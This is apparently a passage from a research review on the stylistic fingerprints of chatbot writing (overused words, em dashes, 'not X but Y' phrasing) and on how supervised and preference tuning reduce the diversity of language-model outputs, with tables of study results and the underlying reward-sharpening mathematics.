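Holzwarth and colleagues then searched for groups of words large enough that nearly every processed paper should contain at least one. In that case *m* is close to 1 and the minimum is close to the true share. In simulated data, where they knew the true share, the method was accurate to within 2 percentage points.

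Holzwarth and colleagues applied the new method to 1.19 million papers from PubMed Central, an open-access archive. They estimate that models had processed 53 per cent of the abstracts from 2025 and 68 per cent of those from December. They also estimate that models had edited at least part of the main text in 89 per cent of December's papers. For abstracts from 2024, the new method gives 31 per cent, more than double the minimum estimated by the older method. The two estimates come from different collections, but Holzwarth and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to the older method's tendency to underestimate.

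The weakest part of the calculation is the expected share, which assumes that people's own vocabulary has kept following its 2018 to 2022 trend. The method counts unaided writing as machine-assisted if researchers have picked up words from chatbots, and misses some real use if they have started to avoid those words. Holzwarth and colleagues think both effects are small, and point to a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley in which over 70 per cent of respondents used language models to help with writing.

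### Juzek and Ward's 21 words

A word can become more common for reasons unrelated to chatbots, so Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, checked whether ChatGPT overuses the words that had spread. To find those words, they compared how often each word occurred in PubMed abstracts in 2020 and in early 2024. They went through the largest increases by hand, discarding words with an obvious explanation, such as "omicron", until they had 50 words without one.

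Next, they took 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and had GPT-3.5 summarise each one and write a new abstract from the summary. They kept a word only if it was significantly more common in the GPT-3.5 abstracts than in the originals. This excluded "mash", although its use had increased tenfold. The final list has 21 forms of 14 different words, including "intricate", "realm", "garnered" and "surpassing".

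Juzek and Ward found that "delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words between 2020 and 2024, and "underscores" from 4.50 to 45.19. The increase for "delves" is about 68-fold, compared with Kobak and colleagues' ratio of 28, partly because Juzek and Ward used 2020 as their baseline instead of a projected trend. This choice matters because almost all of the 21 words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT came out, so chatbots seem to have accelerated these trends more than started them.

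The list is also specific to scientific abstracts and to GPT-3.5. It doesn't include "camaraderie" or "tapestry", the words that GPT-4o overused most in Reinhart and colleagues' experiment, which covered fiction and other genres.

### "Not X but Y" and lists of three

Some of the best-known signs of chatbot writing are constructions, which are harder to count than words. One rejects a description and replaces it with a grander one, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." Classical rhetoric calls this kind of self-correction epanorthosis. In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) counted three versions of it ("not X, but Y", "not only X but Y" and "Not X. Y") in human texts and in texts by three Claude models.

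| Kind of text | Human, per 10,000 words | Claude, per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 |

In speeches, the models used the construction about twice as often as people did, but in informal answers they used it much less often. The excess in speeches came from the two larger models, which used it 37 and 46 times per 10,000 words, while the smallest used it at the same rate as people.

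These figures are only suggestive. The differences for speeches and informal answers had *p*-values of 0.03 and 0.05, and Boggia acknowledges that neither would be significant after correcting for the seven comparisons. The human speeches include some by Jefferson, Lincoln and Theodore Roosevelt, so the gap for speeches may partly reflect changes in oratory since their time.

The counting software could also distort the comparison. When Boggia checked an Italian version by hand, 82 per cent of the cases it found in model text were genuine, but only 17 per cent in human text. The rest were mostly ordinary uses of "but". If the English version makes similar errors, the human rates in the table are much too high. Claude's excess in speeches would then be larger than the table shows, and most of its shortfall in informal answers would disappear.

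The construction has become more common online. In the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) counted it in Common Crawl pages dated after ChatGPT's release. Its frequency nearly tripled, from 0.87 uses per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 2.36 in 2026, but that is still only about one use in every 4,200 words.

There is less evidence on triads, or lists of three ("clear, concise and compelling"). Bestvater and colleagues note that models are more likely than people to list things in threes, but on the web they counted Oxford commas rather than triads. The Oxford comma, the optional comma before "and" in a list of three or more, rose from 34.0 to 55.5 per 10,000 words over the same period. More triads could explain this increase, but so could longer lists or more consistent use of the comma.

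### Em dashes

The em dash (—) is probably the most famous sign of chatbot text. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked twelve models from five companies for 1,000-word essays on everyday topics. Freeburg then repeated the requests with an instruction to write plain prose without markdown, a notation that uses symbols such as asterisks and hyphens to mark bold type and bullet points. The table gives em dashes per 1,000 words for some of the models.

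| Writer | No instruction | "No markdown" instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| GPT-4o | 4.12 | 2.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.53 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Eight published human essays | 3.23 | |

Freeburg suggests that em dashes are a remnant of markdown. Training data contains a lot of markdown, where dashes often separate parts of a document, and models may learn to mark boundaries this way. A model that has to write plain prose drops headings and bullet points but can keep the em dash, which is also ordinary punctuation. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 fit this account. In a further test, GPT-4.1 still used 3.86 em dashes per 1,000 words when the instructions explicitly banned them. However, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost or entirely stopped using them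 when the instruction mentioned only markdown.

According to Freeburg, the tendency to use em dashes comes from training data, and post-training then strengthens or weakens it. The only direct test compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base model produced four em dashes in 8,186 words (0.49 per 1,000), and the tuned version produced none. If both versions used dashes at the same rate, all four would fall in the base model's sample about one time in 20. But the tuned Llama models also produced no em dashes in about 40,000 words from the main experiment, so tuning probably did remove them in this family.

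No one has tested whether tuning explains GPT-4.1's habit by making dashes more common, because OpenAI has not released the model's base version. Freeburg also concedes that the theory is hard to disprove, since it can explain a high rate of dashes by training data and a low one by tuning. Models may instead have learned the habit from digitised nineteenth-century books, or raters may think that dashes look educated.

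### How markers go out of date

Juzek and Ward repeated their experiment with GPT-4o mini, a later model, and found that the overused words had changed. The table gives occurrences per million words, with the average for PubMed abstracts over all years.

| Word | PubMed | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| delves | 0.3 | 183 | 23 |
| groundbreaking | 1.0 | 39 | 18 |
| boasts | 0.2 | 5 | 0.6 |
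| garnered | 2.7 | 21 | 173 |
| underscores | 4.9 | 60 | 1,049 |
| underscore | 7.9 | 18 | 1,365 |

GPT-4o mini used "delves" about an eighth as often as GPT-3.5, and "underscore" 75 times as often. Some of this may be due to the set-up, because GPT-4o mini worked from summaries GPT-3.5 had written. Juzek and Ward also suggest that developers may have intervened, or that raters may have started to mark down words they recognised. In their rating experiment, people preferred abstracts without the listed words when the alternative had "delve" in its first sentence.

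Punctuation has also changed across OpenAI's models: GPT-4.1 used more than seven times as many em dashes as GPT-5.4. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company had tuned GPT-5.1 to avoid em dashes when users ask it to (Brewster, 2026).

By August 2026, em dashes were no longer a reliable sign of chatbot text in general. The Economist had ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok write versions of its own articles from short summaries, and compared them with the originals, 1.2 million words in total. In the passages that Gruber (2026) quotes, the magazine reports that only Claude used more em dashes than human writers, and that ChatGPT used markedly fewer. The models wrote longer sentences than the journalists, overused "and" more than any other word, and used fewer commas and semicolons and hardly any brackets. They also didn't quote experts, which The Economist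 gives as one reason for the lighter punctuation. The experiment's design may have contributed to the lack of quotations, since a model working from a summary without web access has few to use.

Em dashes have nevertheless continued to spread online. Bestvater and colleagues found about twice as many per 10,000 words in 2026 as in early 2023. Brewster counted em dashes in 1,276 essays from leading Substack newsletters and found that their rate had risen 5.7-fold since before ChatGPT, to nearly five per 1,000 words. Web pages can take time to reflect a change in the newest chatbots, because a web archive collected in 2026 still contains text that older models wrote.

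People also remove well-known markers, although there is less evidence for this. Holzwarth and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Geng and Trotta on writers who deliberately avoid words associated with chatbots. Kobak and colleagues suspect that native English speakers are better at spotting and deleting unnatural words in a model's suggestions. In their data, the gap for 2024 was about 5 points for Britain and about 20 for South Korea. British researchers may have used chatbots less or edited the output more carefully.

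The Pew data may show the start of a similar change on the web. Between late 2025 and early 2026, the rate of 27 typical AI words and phrases, such as "tapestry" and "pivotal", fell from 28.2 to 26.0 per 10,000 words, while the share of .com pages with significant signs of AI authorship rose from 6.6 to 9.4 per cent. One small dip could be chance, and long word lists seem to remain useful markers for longer than single words. Holzwarth and colleagues found that almost all of the 379 style words from 2024 were still more common in 2025 abstracts than before ChatGPT.

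### Evidence about a corpus and about one text

A marker that is weak evidence about a single text can be strong evidence about a large collection. If models processed 68 per cent of abstracts in December 2025, the equation above implies that "these" appeared in 58 per cent of the processed abstracts and 33 per cent of the others. Finding the word in an abstract would therefore raise the probability that a model had processed it from 68 to about 79 per cent, and not finding it would lower the probability to about 57 per cent. But with around 11,000 papers a month, the sampling error in the word's frequency is only about half a percentage point, so chance can't explain the 17-point gap between its frequency in all abstracts, 50 per cent, and the 33 per cent in unprocessed ones.

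Rare markers are stronger evidence about the texts that contain them. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected in 2024, so nearly all its uses that year were excess, and a model had probably processed any given abstract that used it. But at 14 occurrences per million words, only about one abstract in 280 would contain it. Its presence also doesn't show whether a model wrote the whole abstract or corrected one sentence, or whether the author picked up the word from reading chatbot prose. Kobak and colleagues say their method can't identify which individual abstracts a model processed.

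This reasoning also works only for the kind of text the figures came from. "Boasts" is on Juzek and Ward's list because it is rare in medical abstracts, at 0.16 occurrences per million words. In a collection of mostly news text, it occurred 14.11 times per million, more often than in GPT-3.5's abstracts. Journalists commonly use the word in phrases such as "the hotel boasts a rooftop pool."

In their guide to signs of AI writing, excerpted in FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025), Wikipedia's editors warn that some signs, particularly punctuation, may not apply outside Wikipedia. They compare chatbots' em dash use only with non-professional writing of the same genre. Professional writers' use of em dashes varies widely. Freeburg's eight published essays ranged from 0.33 to 17.12 em dashes per 1,000 words, so an essay with nine per 1,000 words could be by Claude Opus 4.6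 or by a person who uses dashes often.

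## Does preference tuning make a model's outputs more alike?

The feature counts above don't show whether tuned models repeat themselves. To test for that, researchers compare several answers to the same prompt from each version of a model. The result depends heavily on whether they compare wording or meaning.

### Measures of variety

One group of measures counts n-grams, which are runs of *n* words. The basic version divides the number of different n-grams in a set of answers by the total number of n-grams. Longer texts repeat themselves more, so many studies use expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD), which compare the number of different n-grams with the number expected if the same amount of text were drawn at random.

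Mean embedding distance measures how much answers differ in meaning. An embedding model converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers then calculate a similarity score for every pair of lists. The score is 1 for identical answers and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They subtract each score from 1 and average the results.

The Vendi score, from Friedman and Dieng's *The Vendi Score* (2022), turns the same similarities into an effective number of different answers. The similarities between *n* answers go into a table with *n* rows and *n* columns, and every entry is then divided by *n*. The table's eigenvalues, written λ, are numbers that add up to 1 and reflect how evenly the answers spread over independent directions of meaning. The score is:

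Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

The measure ranges from 1, when all the answers are identical, to *n*, when they have nothing in common (*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, 2026).

The table below applies the measures to three sets of three answers to the request "Write a metaphor about time". The similarities are invented. Every pair has a similarity of 0.9 in the first set and 1/3 in the second, while the three pairs in the third set have similarities of 1, 0 and 0.

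| Three answers | Distinct words | Mean distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time is a river. Hours flow like water. Our days stream past. | 12 of 12 | 0.10 | 1.3 |
| Time is a river. Time is a thief. Time is a sculptor. | 6 of 12 | 0.67 | 2.7 |
| Time is a river. Time is a river. Clocks steal our youth. | 8 of 12 | 0.67 | 1.9 |

The first set has the most varied wording but contains only one idea. The second repeats half its words but has three ideas. The third has the same mean distance as the second, because one very different answer offsets two identical ones, but its Vendi score is lower. The eigenvalues are 0.56, 0.22 and 0.22 for the second set and 0.67, 0.33 and 0 for the third.

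### Losses at each stage of post-training

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023), the first detailed study of the question, compared the stages of RLHF. Models trained with RLHF handled unfamiliar kinds of input better than models trained with SFT, but their outputs were less varied. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* found that SFT and reward-based tuning differ in how they affect the variety of a model's next-token predictions and of its finished outputs.

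Neither result shows how much depends on the training data. To find out, Karouzos and colleagues drew their 16 answers per prompt from three lines of Olmo 3 models that all start from the same 7-billion-parameter base:

- Think models reason at length before they answer. Their SFT data consisted of about 2.3 million worked answers by just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks followed.
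- Instruct models answer directly. They went through the same three stages, but their SFT data came from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models.
- RL-Zero models skipped SFT and DPO and went straight to reinforcement learning.

The 15 tasks included summaries, programming, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. The table gives the average change in mean embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

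| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think models lost most of their variety during SFT, before any preference tuning. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the two teachers, whose answers were probably very similar. When they stopped the Think models from reasoning before answering, accuracy fell by up to 32 per cent on the harder tasks but variety did not recover, so the long reasoning itself was not the cause.

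The Instruct figures are harder to interpret because Instruct SFT started from the Think model that had already been through SFT, not from the base model. On a typical task, it recovered about 40 per cent of the lost variety, so the 38 per cent loss is what remained after that recovery. Nobody has shown how training a base model directly on the same broad data would affect variety.

DPO may also have removed less from the Think models because there was less left to remove. That can't be the whole explanation, because it removed a smaller share of what remained, 4 of 38 points (about 11 per cent) compared with 23 of 62 (37 per cent) for the Instruct models. The preference data differed too, since a GPT model had judged some of the Instruct pairs.

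The RL-Zero models kept much of their variety partly because training had changed them so little. They solved 50 to 61 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems at the first attempt, compared with 56 per cent for the base model and 93 per cent for the Think model. In the Instruct line, however, reinforcement learning reduced variety on the same problems by an amount equal to 37 per cent of the base model's variety, probably by concentrating on one dominant way of solving them.

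### New wording for the same content

From the base model to the final Think model, the stories became more varied in wording (EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80) but more alike in meaning (mean embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20). The effective number of different stories out of 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6.

The sampling settings may exaggerate the rise in EAD. Karouzos and colleagues ran every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0. A low temperature tends to make base models repeat themselves, which would lower their EAD. It would also reduce the variety of meaning in the base model's outputs, so tuning could reduce that variety more than the table shows.

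On PRISM, a collection of questions about values and controversial topics, the Think models lost 78 per cent of their variety. But when Karouzos and colleagues used a classifier to compare pairs of answers, the Think models' answers still contradicted each other more often than they agreed, unlike those of the Instruct models. This test doesn't distinguish a real range of opinions from inconsistency.

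### How much of the loss is fewer mistakes

A model's outputs can become less varied simply because it makes fewer mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured variety on six tasks with checkable answers, first among all 16 outputs and then among only the correct ones. Any loss of variety that remained among the correct outputs was genuine narrowing.

| Task | Share of the loss that was genuine narrowing |
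|---|---|
| Following checkable instructions, such as a word limit (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three sets of problems) | 57–64% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | under 10% |

In programming, most of the lost variety consisted of errors, so losing it was no drawback. The same calculation can't be done for stories, because a story can't be wrong in the way a program can. GPT-4.1 mini, acting as judge, chose the tuned models' stories over the base model's in more than 97 per cent of comparisons, so the loss of variety came with a large gain in quality. RL-Zero kept almost all the variety in its stories, but the judge did not favour them over the base model's.

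### Human-written and machine-written examples

In an earlier study, *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, the same team (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared training methods on summaries. They trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and drew 16 summaries of each of 500 texts. The mean embedding distance was 0.46 after SFT on summaries by Reddit users, 0.24 after DPO on human preferences, and 0.32 after ORPO, which combines imitation and preference tuning in one step.

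Another version of the experiment used summaries written by a larger model as the examples for SFT and as the preferred answers in preference tuning, with the original human summaries as the rejected answers. Distance fell to 0.07 to 0.08 for DPO and similar methods. Reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on the same data kept more variety, with distances of 0.22 to 0.25.

The tuned models had also copied their teacher's habits. About 10 per cent of their summaries opened with "The article discusses" and then said what the author argues or recommends, whether the article was about food, a Greek island or football. The teacher used this formula at nearly the same rate, while people used it in 0.2 per cent of their summaries. The experiment shows that preference tuning is much more damaging with some data than with other data, but it can't show which stage caused the collapse because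 both stages used machine-written text.

### Fiction

Measures of meaning do not capture whether the answers have also become more alike in style. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this in fiction, using four successive versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. They used 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 that writers wrote from prompts, and 100 from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish. They cut each story at four points and had every version of the model write five continuations from each cut.

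The table shows the results for *The New Yorker*. The first measure is how unevenly the topic shifts from sentence to sentence, which is high when a story stays on one topic and then jumps to another. The second is the squared MMD between the model's style and the human authors', calculated from embeddings that capture style instead of content. The third is how much style varies between stories.

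| Version | Unevenness of topic shifts | Distance from human style | Variation in style (human = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 0.105 | | 1.00 |
| Base | 0.096 | 0.25 | 6.03 |
| After SFT | 0.089 | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| After DPO | 0.081 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.081 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Here, tuning moved the average style away from human writing and also reduced variation. The base model was closest to human style on average, but its stories varied six times as much as the human ones, so it was erratic rather than humanlike. SFT brought the variation close to the human level, and DPO reduced it to about half that level.

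The largest drop, from 6.03 to 0.84, may not be entirely due to training, because the base model received only the opening of the story, while the later versions also received a chat format and an instruction to continue it. This doesn't affect the comparison between SFT and DPO, since both versions were prompted the same way. When Li and colleagues compared the five continuations of a single opening, they found that the stages after SFT caused most of the reduction in stylistic variation. The variation was 0.83 times the base level after SFT, and between 0.37 and 0.43 times after DPO and reinforcement learning.

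Post-training also changed the emotional content. About 20 per cent of the human authors' sentences expressed conflict, compared with 47 per cent of the base model's and 7.5 per cent of the final model's. The share of neutral sentences was 29 per cent in the human text, 13 per cent in the base model's and 45 per cent in the final model's. The model's writing therefore went from more dramatic than the human authors' to much less dramatic.

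The continuations also became more alike across the three sources. The largest squared MMD between any two sources was 0.61 for the human writing and 0.01 for the final model's continuations. The model continued stories in nearly the same style whether they began like *The New Yorker* or like an amateur website, and that style was closer to the amateur and prompted stories. "Flattening" here refers only to these measurements, since Li and colleagues did not ask readers whether they noticed it.

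Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 showed similar shifts in emotion and topic between their base and instruction-tuned versions. Style narrowed less consistently, so the figures for OLMo may not apply to other model families.

### Comparisons that change several things at once

Few developers release a model from every stage, so most studies compare a base model with a finished assistant. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) instead compared two generations, with base models from 2023 (LLaMA, Falcon and Mistral) in the older group and instruction-tuned models such as Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o in the newer one. Each model wrote opening paragraphs for *New York Times* articles from the headline and the first three words.

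Gude and colleagues analysed every sentence with a detailed computer grammar of English and counted how often each type of construction and word appeared. From these counts they calculated the Shannon index, which is the sum in the Vendi formula with the share of each type in place of λ. It is high when a text uses many types about equally often. Human journalists had the most varied constructions, and their figures barely changed between 2023 and 2025. The newer models had less varied constructions than the older ones. Their range of word types was also much narrower than that of the older models, which had used a wider range than the journalists.

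The change is clearest in sentence length. About a third of the journalists' sentences had 15 tokens or fewer, compared with 35 to 39 per cent for the older models and 1 to 4 per cent for the newer ones. Model size can't explain all of this drop, since the share for Mistral's 7-billion-parameter models fell from 38 to 4 per cent.

However, the prompt changed along with the models. The older models continued the text, while the newer ones had instructions to act as a professional journalist and write a paragraph of several sentences, which could discourage fragments and short sentences. The comparison also mixes the effects of SFT, preference tuning and newer pretraining data. The newer assistants wrote more uniform news prose, but the comparison can't establish that preference tuning was the cause.

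*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) concludes the opposite, that alignment training does not cause the typical AI style. Mahapatra measured how often 24 features, such as bullet points, semicolons and "delve into", appeared in 1,000 essays per model, and divided each rate by the rate in a large collection of ordinary text. The table gives the average ratio for four pairs of models.

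| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | 0.46 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, which Mahapatra takes as evidence that tuning made no difference. But the ratio rose in three of the four pairs, and the average change across all four was an increase of 373 per cent. The test had little chance of detecting even a large effect, because a few extreme features dominate the averages. OLMo's instruction-tuned model used markdown headings at about 2,100 times the normal rate, and this alone accounts for more than four fifths of the model's average of 104.6.

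Mahapatra also found only a weak correlation (0.21) between a model's size and its average ratio. A sample of 13 models could easily miss a moderate relationship, so this result only weakly supports the claim that training objectives matter more than scale. Because the ratios are averages, they measure a shift in style and not a loss of variation.

### Similarity between companies' models

People who used different chatbots would still get some variety if each company's model settled on different answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Artificial Hivemind* by drawing 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests from real conversations. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity between one model's responses to the same request was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

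Some of the overlap was word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both began descriptions of a phone case with "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself".

The similarity scores need a baseline. Responses to different requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and some vocabulary. A revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* acknowledges that the two sets of scores are not a matched comparison. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, used the original responses to measure how similar two answers are when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the lowest average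 similarities between models.

Between 20 and 32 per cent of these different-idea pairs scored above 0.8. Among pairs of responses by the same model, 61 per cent did, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. The excess is real, but much smaller than the original comparison implied. Because different ideas can score as similar, a low Vendi score does not always mean that ideas are missing. Three different metaphors with pairwise similarities of 0.7, for example, would score 1.9 instead of 3. The exact figures depend on the embedding model, and Karouzos and colleagues used a different one.

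Counting the ideas directly avoids this problem. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 90 per cent of 2,150 responses from 43 of the original models, and in 81 per cent of 750 responses from 15 newer models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Models from competing companies clearly give similar answers to this request. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics the researchers tried, and the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time. No one has collected a reliable set of human answers to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues tried, but suspected that chatbots wrote most of the submissions.

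Jiang and colleagues did not trace the cause, which could be preference tuning, shared pretraining text or companies training on each other's outputs.

### Separating preference tuning from supervised fine-tuning

Only the studies that measured a model both before and after preference tuning can isolate its effect. The table shows how much of the variety remaining after SFT was lost during preference tuning.

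| Comparison | After SFT | After preference tuning | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think, 15 tasks (meaning, % of base) | 38 | 34 | 11% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, 15 tasks (meaning, % of base) | 62 | 39 | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, summaries (meaning, distance) | 0.46 | 0.24 | 48% |
| OLMo 32B, stories (style, relative to base) | 0.83 | 0.37–0.43 | 48–55% |

Preference tuning makes outputs more alike. In these experiments it typically removed between a third and a half of the variety that SFT had left, and much less when SFT had already removed most of it. This range is rough because the measures differ, all four cases used DPO, and the last case also includes models after reinforcement learning. The effect of SFT varied even more. It removed 17 per cent of the variety in the stories, which was less than preference tuning removed, and 62 per cent in the Think models, where it was by far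 the larger cause.

Even perfect measurements at each training stage would not fully separate the two causes. Much of the SFT data for Olmo 3 came from released assistants, which had been through their own post-training. If preference tuning had narrowed those assistants' answers, a model trained to imitate them would inherit the narrowing, which would then be measured as a loss of diversity at SFT.

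## Why does learning from preferences produce this style?

Preference tuning can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong habit in the model. The mathematics behind RLHF and DPO explains this amplification, which can both shift the average style and reduce variety. Which habits a model picks up depends on what raters and reward models favour and on how the model wrote before tuning, so the mathematics alone is not enough to predict them.

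### From choices to rewards

A reward model has to convert many choices between pairs of answers into one score per answer. Developers usually do this with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. If two answers *y* and *y′* have rewards *r*(*y*) and *r*(*y′*), the probability that a rater prefers *y* is:

P(*y* beats *y′*) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y′*))))

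The probability *p* that raters prefer *y* depends only on the difference between the rewards, which is ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). A 50 per cent preference gives a difference of 0, 52.4 per cent gives 0.096, and 80 per cent gives 1.39. The formula does not distinguish disagreement between raters from indecision, so 80 per cent could mean that four raters in five always choose *y*, or that every rater chooses it four times in five.

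### From rewards to a tuned model

Developers then adjust the model to maximise:

average reward − *β* × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π(*y*) ÷ π_ref(*y*)) over the answers the model in training produces. It is zero when the two models are identical, and grows as π gives more probability to answers π_ref would rarely produce. The number *β* sets how heavily the divergence counts against the reward.

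An appendix to *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible solution in a few lines. Differentiating the objective with respect to the probability of one answer, while requiring all the probabilities to add up to 1, and setting the result to zero gives:

ln π*(y) = ln π_ref(y) + r(y) ÷ β + a constant

Taking exponentials of both sides gives:

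π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Each answer's new probability is its original probability multiplied by exp(*r*(*y*) ÷ *β*), rescaled so that the new probabilities add up to 1. DPO has the same solution.

Suppose a model can use either of two synonyms in a sentence, and raters choose the version with one of them 52.4 per cent of the time. The table shows how often the tuned model would use the favoured word, depending on *β* and on how often the reference model used it.

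| *β* | Reference model uses it 50% of the time | Reference model uses it 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.4% | 5.5% |
| 0.1 | 72% | 12% |
| 0.05 | 87% | 26% |
| 0.01 | 99.99% | 99.9% |

At *β* = 0.1, for example, dividing the reward difference of 0.096 by *β* gives 0.96, and exp(0.96) is about 2.6. The favoured word is then about 2.6 times as likely as its synonym, so it appears in 72 per cent of the cases where the model uses one of the two.

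*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves the general result for two possible answers. If a share *p* of raters prefers an answer *y*, its probability after tuning is proportional to π_ref(*y*) × *p*^(1/*β*). The paper reports that developers usually set *β* between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises *p* to a power between 10 and 100. If raters split 80 to 20 and *β* = 0.1, a model that was equally likely to give either answer before tuning would give the majority's answer 99.9999 per cent of the time afterwards.

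The right-hand column of the table shows that a shift can increase variety. When a rare word rises from 5 to 26 per cent, the model's choice between the synonyms becomes more varied. The variety disappears only if the word goes on to replace its synonym almost completely.

Slocum and colleagues also apply their result to synonyms when a rater has no strong preference between them, and conclude that the tuned model would use one of them nearly all the time. An exact tie would leave the original probabilities unchanged, but chance can easily create an imbalance. If raters who don't care about the choice make 100 comparisons, a split of 55 to 45 is unremarkable, and at *β* = 0.1 it would give the word chosen more often a share of 88 per cent. Such random imbalances could be one reason why assistants from different companies have different favourite words.

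Sharpening is useful when disagreement between raters is mostly error. If 80 per cent of raters recognise the correct answer to a sum, the model should give that answer every time. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on 37 per cent of comparisons in the dataset they used, and that much of this disagreement was probably noise. However, the same objective also applies to choices between synonyms, and it treats errors and differences in taste alike.

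Real training stops well short of the theoretical optimum. In the previous section's experiments, preference tuning typically removed a third to a half of the variety left after SFT, far less than these formulas would suggest for any strong preference. The formulas show which way training pushes a model and how the pressure depends on *β*, but they can't predict the frequency of a particular word.

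### Does the KL penalty cause the narrowing?

Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for the loss of variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues instead that maximising the average reward causes the loss and that the penalty only counteracts it. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), a theoretical study, also finds that variety keeps falling without a penalty. Adding one preserves some of the base model's variety but makes the model less accurate on its training tasks.

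The formula supports the view that the penalty resists narrowing. As *β* approaches zero, all the probability goes to the answer with the highest reward, while a larger *β* keeps the model closer to the reference model.

Slocum and colleagues object that the KL penalty both encourages variety and keeps the model close to the reference model. KL divergence equals cross-entropy, which is high when the model writes things the reference model would find unlikely, minus entropy, which is high when the model's answers are varied. Raising *β* to protect variety therefore also holds the model more closely to the reference model's habits. Preserving an 80 to 20 split would require a *β* of 1, 10 to 100 times the usual setting. At its usual strength, the penalty does little to prevent the narrowing, though it doesn't cause it.

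### Typicality bias

The formula sharpens whatever raters prefer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters share a preference for familiar text, which they call typicality bias. They connect it to well-known findings in psychology. For example, people tend to like things more after repeated exposure and to judge text that is easy to process as more truthful.

They use the reference model's log-probability as a measure of how typical an answer is, and split the reward into two main parts:

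r(y) = r_true(y) + α × ln π_ref(y)

Here r_true is the answer's real quality and *α* is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the tuned model gives:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y) ÷ β)

For answers of equal quality, the last factor is the same and cancels out, so tuning raises the original probabilities to a power greater than 1. The table shows the effect on four equally good answers when *α*/*β* is 5, which makes the power 6.

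| Answer | Before tuning | Probability to the power of 6 | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.004096 | 83.8% |
| B | 30% | 0.000729 | 14.9% |
| C | 20% | 0.000064 | 1.3% |
| D | 10% | 0.000001 | 0.02% |

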